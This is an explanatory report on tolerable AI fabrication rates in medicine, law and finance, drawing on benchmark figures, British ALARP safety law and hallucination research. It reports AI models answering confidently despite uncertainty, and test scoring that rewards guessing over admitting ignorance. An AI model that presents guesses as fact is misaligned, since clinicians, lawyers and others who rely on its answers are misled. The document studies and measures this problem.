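# Tolerable fabrication rates for AI in medicine, law and finance

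## What is a fabrication rate, and what does it mean to tolerate one?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Much of what they write is accurate, but some of it is false, and the false statements read just like the accurate ones. A model may cite a nonexistent court case, for example, or give a drug dose that appears in no guideline. Developers have made such statements rarer, but no known method removes them entirely. Doctors, lawyers and financial firms use the systems anyway, so somebody has to decide what rate of false statements is acceptable for each use.

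Under British safety law, those responsible for a risk that cannot be eliminated must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Applying this test to false statements from AI is still largely a proposal, and it is unclear whether it could yield an acceptable rate. No regulator appears to have set a numerical limit. Setting one would first require deciding what to count, and the published figures are a poor guide to that.

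### Fabrication, omission and other errors

A fabrication is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Journalists and AI companies mostly call it a "hallucination". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the word for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and for output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST also records a complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" make software sound human. The complaint is fair, and "fabrication" should not imply an intent to deceive.

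The word "unsupported" matters because a statement can be true by luck. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants at a workshop the agency held in February 2025 worried about answers that were accurate but outside a medical product's intended scope. Such answers come from the underlying model's general knowledge, which no one has approved for medical use, and the next such answer may be wrong.

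The words "presents as fact" matter too, because a reader who is warned that an answer may be wrong can check it. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 answered confidently despite being unsure.

An omission is relevant information that the system had but left out, and a wrongful refusal to answer counts as one. Anyone measuring fabrications has to measure omissions too, because the easiest way to make a system fabricate less is to make it answer less. The MHRA workshop examined one example, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from a database of British clinical guidance and withholds a response when it finds nothing relevant. Reviewers checked all the outputs by hand. In 333 tests, SmartGuideline produced no fabrication that could plausibly have misled a clinician making a decision, while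 GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, produced 6 in 80 tests (7.5%). But SmartGuideline returned "cannot answer" 35 times (10.5%) when the information was available, and GPT-4o never did. Participants argued that some omissions do as much harm as a false statement, especially when the clinician doesn't know that anything is missing. AutoMedica later reworked the tool to reduce omissions.

Conversely, a model that abstains less often can give more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of a set of factual questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. The newer model also attempted more questions, and its wrong answers, as a share of all the questions, rose by the same 1.8 percentage points. Anthropic described the same pattern in Mythos 5.1, which abstains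 less often than Mythos 5 and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

Misreading a supplied source is a different kind of failure. If a referral letter gives a dose of 5 mg and the AI summary gives 50 mg, NIST's term "confabulation" would cover the error, but a checker can catch it by comparing the two documents. Catching an invented case citation requires a search of outside sources. Tests for the two failures therefore differ. Vectara, an AI company, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise articles from a non-public collection. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) extends the idea to answering questions from supplied documents and turning data into text. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means that software first fetches relevant documents and the model then writes from them.) A good score on such a test is not evidence of how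 the same model performs without a supplied document.

Fabrication is hardest to distinguish from ordinary error. A poor recommendation is an error but not a fabrication, because it asserts no false fact. If a clerk typed the wrong date into a record and the system copied it, the date is false, but the fault lies in the record, and a better model would copy it too. An arithmetic mistake could be classed as either. Tests of factual recall tend to count a wrong answer as a hallucination whatever caused it.

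### A rate needs a unit

A fabrication rate is the share of some unit that contains a fabrication, and the unit can be a claim, an answer, a document or a whole case. The choice changes the number enormously. Take a system that writes documents of 20 factual claims each, with an error rate of 1% per claim. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a document contains at least one is

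1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. With 100 claims per document it is 63%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first system as 1% wrong, and a customer who opened the documents could truthfully complain that nearly one in five had something false in it.

Any estimate of how many documents contain errors depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each document makes 20 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong. If every document were either entirely false or entirely sound, only 1% of documents would be affected. If no document contained more than one error, 20% would be. A rate per claim therefore determines the rate per document only loosely, and anyone who cares about the rate per document should measure it directly. To keep 99% of these documents free of errors, with independent errors, the system could get only about one claim in 2,000 wrong.

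The unit can change which system looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models of 2025, gives error rates by claim and by response for several models. The o3 model was marginally better than GPT-4o by claim, with 12.7% of claims wrong against 12.9%, but worse by response, with at least one major wrong claim in 22.0% of responses against 20.6%. Length is one likely reason, since the average o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims to GPT-4o's 6.8, and a longer answer has more room for errors.

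It makes sense to measure a fabrication rate per unit of output that a person acts on. A lawyer files a whole brief, and one invented case can ruin it, so a rate per sentence would make the system look more reliable than it is. A pharmacist who asks one question about a drug acts on one answer, so the rate should be per answer.

### What current systems score

The published figures for 2026 vary with the task and with the denominator, sometimes more than with the model.

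Artificial Analysis maintains one of the more transparent tests, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in which models answer questions on business, health, law and other fields from memory. Its headline hallucination rate is unusual because it divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, which implies that it got about 12% of all questions wrong. Dividing that 12% by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

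Both numbers are legitimate. The 57% measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The 12% is closer to what a user with this kind of question would want to know. But a model that refused every question would score 0% on the first measure, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes third on it with 8%. A buyer who ranked products by that measure alone could choose one that answers hardly any questions.

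OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for that model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives no unit. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that the figure began at 4.2%, fell to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". That may be true, but noise of that size would be about as large as the result itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the accompanying technical document omits the number of test items, which is needed to calculate the sampling error.

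That document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a test with a clearer design. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and measured how often a new model's response contained any error. OpenAI warns that it chose hard cases deliberately and that the true rate in everyday use should be much lower. A figure from this test would therefore overstate the risk to an ordinary user, and a figure from easy questions would understate it.

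| Source | Model | Task | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Internal benchmark | Not stated | 4.2% |
| Artificial Analysis | Gemini 4 Carbon | Factual questions from memory | Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | 4% |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 | Factual questions from memory | Wrong answers per question not answered correctly | about 57% |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 | Factual questions from memory | Wrong answers per question asked | about 12% |

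The first two rows look nearly identical and have almost nothing to do with each other.

Companies also publish relative improvements, which are even weaker evidence. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects evidence on public claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than an earlier model on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Halving a system's fabrication rate could take it from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a hospital might reasonably refuse a system at 10% and accept one at 0.1%.

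### Severity and risk

Even a well-defined fabrication rate doesn't measure how much each fabrication matters. The evaluation of SmartGuideline classed a fabrication as major if it could have affected a clinical decision, and minor otherwise. Outside medicine, a major fabrication can similarly be defined as one that could change a decision by the person relying on it. Some benchmarks already make this distinction. Artificial Analysis describes a test of legal work, drawn from 120 private tasks, in which a piece of work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination. This sets the limit on serious fabrications at zero per document, while allowing some trivial ones.

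NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. A system that gets the name of a clinic wrong in 2% of letters may pose less risk than one that gets a dose wrong in 0.1%, although its fabrication rate is twenty times higher. The consequences also depend on how the text is used. NIST gives the example of a faulty summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The same error might do no harm in a draft that a specialist rewrites from the original notes. The MHRA's participants noted that risk grows when output spreads through a large meeting, and that existing risk frameworks don't account for how well users can detect a fabrication. A model's level of risk therefore depends on its deployment context, meaning a particular task with its own users, checks and consequences of error.

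### Tolerating a risk

Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of a benefit, while monitoring it and being ready to reduce it further or stop the activity that causes it. This differs from treating a risk as negligible, which means no longer paying attention to it. People confuse the two when they call an error rate "acceptable". A firm that regards the occasional misspelt name in its internal meeting notes as negligible need do nothing more, but a hospital that tolerates a small rate of wrong doses in draft letters must be able to name the benefit and keep measuring the errors.

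A fabrication rate can therefore stop being tolerable even if it stays the same. If an inexpensive new check would catch half of the wrong doses, the old rate becomes hard to defend, even though nobody objected to it the year before. The benefit of using the AI can also shrink, for instance if staff find that correcting its drafts takes as long as writing them.

Participants in the MHRA workshop came close to this idea when they suggested thresholds for acceptable hallucination levels, such as a percentage, that would apply before approval and be monitored once the product was in use. Some also placed clinical documentation in a "caution zone", where AI could work only under close human supervision. The MHRA presents these as workshop findings, not as its policy. The law in force, the Medical Device Regulations 2002, requires a product's benefits to outweigh its known and reasonably foreseeable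 risks but does not set a numerical limit.

Several parties could set the tolerable rate. A developer knows its model best but often cannot foresee how it will be used. The organisation that deploys the system knows the use, and NIST's voluntary framework leaves the level of risk tolerance to whoever applies it. That is flexible, but it also lets the party that gains from the system decide how much error other people must bear. A professional body could set a standard for its members, and a regulator could make one binding, though neither would have many existing standards to draw on. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with "limited quantitative benchmarks". If none of these parties sets a rate, the decision falls to a court, which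 will usually be considering one fabrication that has already caused harm and may have little reason to ask how rare it was.

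## Where do tolerable-risk bands and the ALARP test come from?

### Edwards v National Coal Board

British courts decide whether an employer did enough to prevent an accident by applying a rule that goes back to a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that doesn't bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree that nobody had known was there.

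The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless they could show that this was not "reasonably practicable". *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002) recounts how the two sides argued the case. Timber already supported about half of the 400-yard road. Edwards's lawyers argued that all of it should have been supported, and that the court should ignore cost. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, replied that there had been no sign of the defect, and that propping every road in every mine would be "an altogether impossible burden". The trial judge sided with the Board.

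The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1949. All three judges accepted that a precaution could cost too much to be reasonably practicable, but the Board lost because it had not proved that this one did. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "in money, time or trouble". An owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, and must weigh them before the accident. The Board could not show that it had done so because, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British advice organisation, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had support.

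The judges disagreed about which roads the calculation should cover. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died and saw no reason why the Board could not have timbered the rest of it. Asquith thought the calculation covered all the Board's roads, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would appear. Lord Justice Tucker looked mainly at the road where Edwards died but would have considered evidence of a plan. The Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, and it might have shown that it was securing roads in order of priority and had not yet reached this one. Gilles concludes that the lawyers and judges were new to cost-benefit analysis. The only precedent they cited was *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, in which Lord Atkin had excused a mine owner for leaving a machine unguarded for a few minutes during a repair, because the danger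 was so brief and any other protection would have been disproportionate.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has since combined the wide and narrow views. In its principles for inspectors, HSE expects employers to assess risk across the whole system. If a measure would cost too much to apply everywhere, it expects them to consider whether the measure is still reasonable where the risk is high or the measure is cheap. Under this approach, a hospital might be required to have a pharmacist check AI-drafted letters that change a dose, but not every letter the AI system drafts.

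### The Health and Safety at Work Act

Parliament made the miners' phrase central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Employers must ensure the health, safety and welfare of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they owe a similar duty to other people their work puts at risk. The European Commission later challenged this qualification in court and lost. Risk specialists tend to say "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE treats the two phrases as the same test.

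Like *Edwards*, Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk. A duty-holder accused of failing in such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. One who kept no record of the reasoning behind a decision will struggle to reconstruct it for a court. A duty-holder also cannot argue that it lacked the money for a precaution, because HSE disregards an individual firm's ability to afford one.

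The Act already covers some uses of AI. An employer's duty to control workplace risks extends to the risks that AI creates, according to minutes of a January 2026 board meeting at HSE (2026). But the Act is about health, safety and welfare. A wrong dose in an AI-drafted letter can injure someone, while an invented precedent in a legal brief or a false figure in a financial report will usually lead to financial loss or an unfair hearing. In law and finance, ALARP would therefore be only an analogy unless a regulator with power over those fields adopted it.

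### Nuclear power and the three bands

A test that only weighed risk against sacrifice would let an employer expose workers to a very high risk as long as every remedy was ruinously expensive. HSE's tolerable-risk bands deal with this by setting an upper limit on risk. The bands came out of a public argument over nuclear power.

Sir Frank Layfield led the inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. In his 1986 report, he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of nuclear risk that workers and the public could tolerate. Until then, most people in the field had regarded the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie the judgement, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which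 it revised in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point. The distinction between tolerating a risk and regarding it as negligible comes from this document. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

HSE based its figures on risks that people already ran. It set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of around 1 in 1,000, the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran a higher risk. For the public it set a limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, 1 in a million, was about the risk of electrocution at home. HSE thought that a risk this small does not worry people or change how they behave, provided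 that it brings some benefit and somebody is taking proper precautions.

Thirteen years after the nuclear document first appeared, HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to every hazard that the 1974 Act covers.

| Band | Yearly risk of death: workers | Yearly risk of death: public | What the duty-holder must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
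| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Assess the risk, reduce it until going further would be grossly disproportionate, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the controls working and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

The upper boundary protects individuals by limiting the risk anyone should have to bear, however much everyone else gains from the activity. Below it, cost starts to count, but less near the top of the middle band, where HSE expects employers to spend a lot even for a marginal improvement, than near the bottom. The legal duty continues below 1 in a million. HSE would not usually press for further reductions at that level, but an employer who could remove a tiny risk for almost nothing must still do so.

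New plants can be held to a stricter limit than existing ones. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed that a new nuclear station should expose no member of the public to a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because modern designs could meet it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

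### Limits on death and limits on error

All these figures are yearly chances that a person will die, not limits on mistakes. A fabrication rate cannot be placed in a band until someone has worked out how often a fabrication leads to injury. Writing "1 in 1,000" from HSE's table into a contract as a tolerable fabrication rate would badly misread the table.

Even for deaths, HSE called its figures "merely guidelines" and admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture and related industries and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were putting their tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks. Similarly, after four young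 people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license adventure centres, although deaths at such centres had been rare. People cared about who bore the risk and who had been careless with it, which an average risk does not measure. They may well care about the same things when an AI fabricates a precedent in a criminal appeal.

The bands also concern the risk to one person, and HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. For a major industrial site, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE warns that this figure may not be valid for very different kinds of risk, so it can't simply be applied to software. But AI could also harm many people at once, since a single faulty update to a model could produce the same error in hundreds of hospitals in the same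 week.

Barnes also proposed capping the average risk to workers at a plant at 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depended entirely on which workers the operator counted. Adding office staff who never went near the radiation would lower the average without making anybody safer. An AI vendor can similarly lower its measured fabrication rate by adding easy questions to a test.

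HSE's rules on hazardous substances are a closer model for a limit on fabrications than the figures for death. HSE explained in 2001 that for many substances nobody could say how likely illness was at a given exposure, so regulators limited the exposure itself. Where a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe level, they set a "maximum exposure limit" at the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. Every employer then had to get as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable. An acceptance threshold for an AI system (an error rate, fixed before testing, that bars the system from use if it does worse) could follow this pattern, with a ceiling that systems can meet on the hardest legitimate task and a duty to do better on easier ones. But such a ceiling reflects what an industry can achieve, which may not be safe.

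### The order of an ALARP argument

Most ALARP arguments involve no calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, starts from "good practice", meaning the precautions that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a particular kind of risk. These come mainly from legislation, approved codes of practice and government guidance, and sometimes from technical standards or the guidance of a professional body. An employer who takes a different approach has to show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well.

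Starting from good practice saves a great deal of work, because whoever established it has already weighed the risk against the cost. It also rules out brief or infrequent exposure as an excuse. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, HSE expects the guard to be there however briefly the machine runs. By the same reasoning, if checking every citation were recognised good practice for AI legal research, a firm could not skip the check because it used the tool only once a month.

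HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of the law, so common practice is not necessarily good practice. Equally, a few employers with unusually strict controls do not oblige everyone else to match them. Both points would matter in a dispute about AI, where one side could cite the many firms that do no checking and the other could cite the few that check everything.

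For complex plant or new technology, good practice may not fully determine what an employer should do. The employer then follows whatever good practice applies and considers what more could be done. The presumption is that the employer will take each further measure, and leaving one out requires comparing the reduction in risk with the sacrifice involved. The employer can often make this comparison by professional judgement, without putting numbers on either side. A simple measure that removes a large risk should be adopted, but a very expensive one that removes very little risk can be left out. If several options pass the test, the employer must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if another is cheaper.

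Formal cost-benefit analysis comes last, for cases that judgement leaves unclear. The analyst expresses both the risk reduction and the sacrifice in money. In an ordinary analysis, a measure fails if it costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP it may still be compulsory, because an employer can leave it out only if the cost is grossly greater than the benefit. HSE's examples are that spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. There is no formula for the cases in between, and HSE has never fixed a disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit that a cost must exceed before an employer may leave a safeguard out. A completed analysis is only one input to the final judgement.

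### Good practice for AI

Fabrication by AI systems counts as a risk from new technology, but some established practices already apply to it. Lawyers were supposed to read the cases they cited, and pharmacists to check unusual doses, long before language models existed. HSE's approach puts those practices first, and a user who dropped them because the AI seemed reliable would already have trouble justifying the decision. Existing practices don't cover, for example, how many outputs to sample each month or whether to suspend a system when its developer changes the underlying model. The user would have to argue those points from first principles, which requires some estimate of the risk, and published fabrication rates are poorly suited to provide one.

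HSE reaches consensus on good practice by consulting employers, trade unions, suppliers and others, which takes time, while AI companies replace their models within months. If a professional body spent two years agreeing that a model's fabrication rate was tolerable, the model would probably have been replaced by the time the guidance came out. Guidance that specified a check, such as opening every cited case, would stay useful for longer because its value doesn't depend on which model wrote the draft.

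HSE accepts that bringing an existing plant up to the standard of a new one may not be reasonably practicable, since modifying a finished plant costs more and the plant may have few years left to run. AI users could not easily claim the same allowance, because switching to a better language model is far cheaper than rebuilding part of a reactor. They would still have to test the new model on the task and might find that it makes different mistakes. But if a model with half the fabrications were available at the same price, having already bought the old one would be a weak defence for continuing to use it.

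Another measure is to have a second AI model check the first, much as engineers often install back-up components of a different design so that one fault won't disable both. But HSE warned in the nuclear document that, in software experiments, designers working independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. Language models that have learned from much of the same text may do so too. Two AI checkers that each miss 10% of fabrications would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, and 10% if they always missed the same ones. A duty-holder who claimed the 1% figure would need evidence for it.

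HSE also allows for cases where no available measure reduces the risk enough, and the activity then has to stop. Stopping a nuclear station would mean losing its electricity, whereas if most AI drafting stopped, people would go back to writing the documents themselves at a known cost. An AI user would therefore find it harder than a reactor operator to argue that the activity has to continue.

### A test under review

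HSE said on a page updated in June 2025 that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and had moved the old versions to the National Archive. It is also republishing the tolerability framework as web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". HSE does not appear to have published the outcome of the review.

A bigger change may come from the nuclear industry, where the bands began. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which recommended that the Government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. Fingleton (2025) attributed part of the industry's high costs and delays to risk aversion, and suspected the same of other sectors. The taskforce also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. *A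 proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a note on the report by the law firm Burges Salmon, traces this idea to a judge in a later case, *Baker v Quantum*, who called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025), the Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years.

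In the same week, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued *Ways of Working* (2025), guidance that applies only to the nuclear industry and adds no legal requirements. It encourages operators to rely on relevant good practice without commissioning new studies, and to stop gathering evidence once a risk is hard to distinguish from those of everyday life. The proposal to drop gross disproportion, by contrast, would amend the law under the 1974 Act and so could reach well beyond nuclear sites. An AI standard drafted around the words "gross disproportion" could end up relying on a term that British safety law no longer uses.

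## How can a fabrication rate be turned into a level of risk?

Whatever test the law ends up using, a duty-holder needs an estimate of how much harm a system will do. Getting there from a fabrication rate means estimating how many fabrications are major, get past review and cause harm, and multiplying:

expected harms = number of outputs × fabrication rate × share that are major × share that review misses × chance that a missed one causes harm

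### One million discharge summaries

Suppose hospitals use AI to draft one million discharge summaries a year. A discharge summary tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Step | Assumed share | Summaries remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts a summary | – | 1,000,000 |
| The draft contains a fabrication | 2% | 20,000 |
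| The fabrication is major | 40% | 8,000 |
| The reviewing doctor misses it | 20% | 1,600 |
| It causes serious harm | 1% | 16 |

After review, 1,600 summaries, or 0.16%, still contain a major fabrication. This residual error results in 16 serious harms a year, or 1.6 per 100,000 summaries.

The same calculation can convert a tolerable level of harm into a fabrication rate. Multiplying the last three percentages shows that one in every 1,250 summaries with a fabrication ends in serious harm. If the hospitals would accept only one serious harm per million summaries, they could allow 1,250 of the million to contain a fabrication, which is a rate of 0.125%, a sixteenth of the original. They could also meet that limit by keeping the same model and cutting the share of major fabrications that doctors miss from 20% to 1.25%, or by cutting the fabrication rate to 0.5% and the missed share to 5%.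 An acceptance threshold for the model therefore makes sense only alongside an assumption about the doctors' review. If busy doctors began to miss 40% of major fabrications, the harm would double without any change in the model.

The figure of 16 is a rough estimate. A hospital can estimate the fabrication rate by checking a sample of drafts, but the chance that a missed fabrication injures someone is largely a matter of judgement. If each of the last three percentages could be half or double its assumed value, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 128.

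Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of the summaries concern simple cases, where 1% contain a fabrication and a major fabrication that reviewers miss has a 0.2% chance of causing serious harm. The other half concern complex cases, where the figures are 3% and 1.8%. The averages across all summaries are still 2% and 1%, but the total rises to 22.4 harms because fabrications are more common in the cases where they are more likely to cause harm. The last percentage in the chain therefore has to come from the fabrications that reviewers miss, not from an average over all patients.

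Engineers have long made such calculations for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that these techniques don't suit AI. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, until someone changes the design. A model that misread one abbreviation for a blood thinner could repeatedly harm patients on that drug, and nobody could tell this from an overall rate of 2%.

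This is a good reason not to treat 2% as a fixed property of a model, like the failure rate of a valve, but a weaker objection to treating it as a survey result. A random sample of drafts shows roughly how many contain a fabrication, whatever the cause, but the estimate holds only while the model, its instructions and the mix of patients stay the same. Khlaaf also proposes that developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work before they assess its risk, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all. For the same reason, each deployment context needs its own version of the chain.

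### From harms to a band

For the public, HSE's bands have boundaries at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The assessor has to settle several things before placing sixteen serious harms a year in one of these bands.

Most serious harms are not deaths. If one in ten of the serious harms in the example were fatal, there would be 1.6 deaths per million summaries, and a patient who left hospital once a year would fall just inside the middle band. That figure leaves out the more than 14 people per million summaries who would survive with injuries such as a stroke or kidney failure. An assessor could count ten such injuries as one death, which would raise the figure to about 3 per million. No measurement can establish that ten is the right number, so whoever chooses it should say that it is a judgment. In law and finance, the bands would need a different scale.

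The bands also measure risk per person per year, while the chain gives risk per document. A patient with a chronic illness who leaves hospital six times a year would run six times the risk, close to 1 in 100,000 on the same assumptions. The true figure is probably higher, since such patients tend to take more drugs and their summaries therefore have more room for error. An assessor who looked only at the average patient would underestimate the risk to this group.

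The risk to each patient can stay the same while the total harm grows. If hospitals doubled the number of AI-drafted summaries by extending the system to new patients, the expected number of serious harms would rise from 16 to 32. A small hospital that produced 10,000 summaries a year would expect one serious harm about every six years, so its managers could easily conclude from experience that the system was safe. The vendor supplies all the hospitals and is in a much better position to notice the pattern, but only if they report their errors to it.

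### The error rate of the practice that AI replaces

A simpler method is to skip the bands and compare the AI's harm with that of whatever it replaces. Doctors also make mistakes when they write discharge summaries. If their summaries led to 25 serious harms per million, switching to the AI in the example would prevent nine serious harms a year, but if they led to ten per million, switching would cause six more a year.

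This comparison covers all kinds of harm without converting them into deaths, and it doesn't hold AI to a standard that nobody meets. But it requires evidence about the old practice, which an organisation may never have collected. That evidence has to include summaries as doctors normally write them, including at the end of a night shift, and the comparison has to count omissions as well as false statements in both the doctors' summaries and the AI's.

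It should also compare the errors that remain after review, because reviewers may not catch both kinds equally well. A consultant's blog post, *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, points out that AI is built to produce plausible output. A model that got the capital of Illinois wrong might answer Chicago, but it wouldn't answer Seattle. The post recommends judging any use of AI by how much harm an error would do and how much work it takes to check for one. The worst uses are those where both are high. Writing discharge summaries may well be one of them, since a wrong dose can injure someone and finding it means checking the patient's records.

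Improving on the old practice would not satisfy ALARP either, because the hospital would still have to adopt any further check that was reasonably practicable. Where the old practice was poor, matching it is a weak standard. The comparison works better as a minimum, since a system that does more harm than the practice it replaces needs some other large benefit to justify it.

### Why models fabricate

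Developers control the fabrication rate more directly than any other part of the chain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology blame fabrication on how developers train and test models.

A model first learns to imitate an enormous body of text. It can learn spelling well because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

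Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so anyone can use it to sort statements into true and false by picking a cut-off and calling everything above it true. Under certain assumptions, the model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the training text contains no errors. Capital cities appear over and over, and models rarely get them wrong.

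References to books and articles fit the theory less well, because models are notorious for inventing them even though people mention the same publications many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, that a neural network may be worse than a database for storing titles.

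None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a finished product, because a model can decline to answer. The consultant's blog post asserts that models will always hallucinate because there are far more possible questions than a model has room to store answers for, but that shows only that a model can't answer everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never fabricate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use to a hospital. The difficulty is to make a model that stays useful and declines at the right moments.

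Later training reduces fabrication, but most tests encourage guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they end up favouring the ones that guess.

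Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it fabricated nearly four times as often. When told to guess whenever it was unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, so declining had avoided almost ten wrong answers for every right answer lost.

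### A limit on each answer

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

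Since 1 − t is positive, the score is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and decline otherwise.

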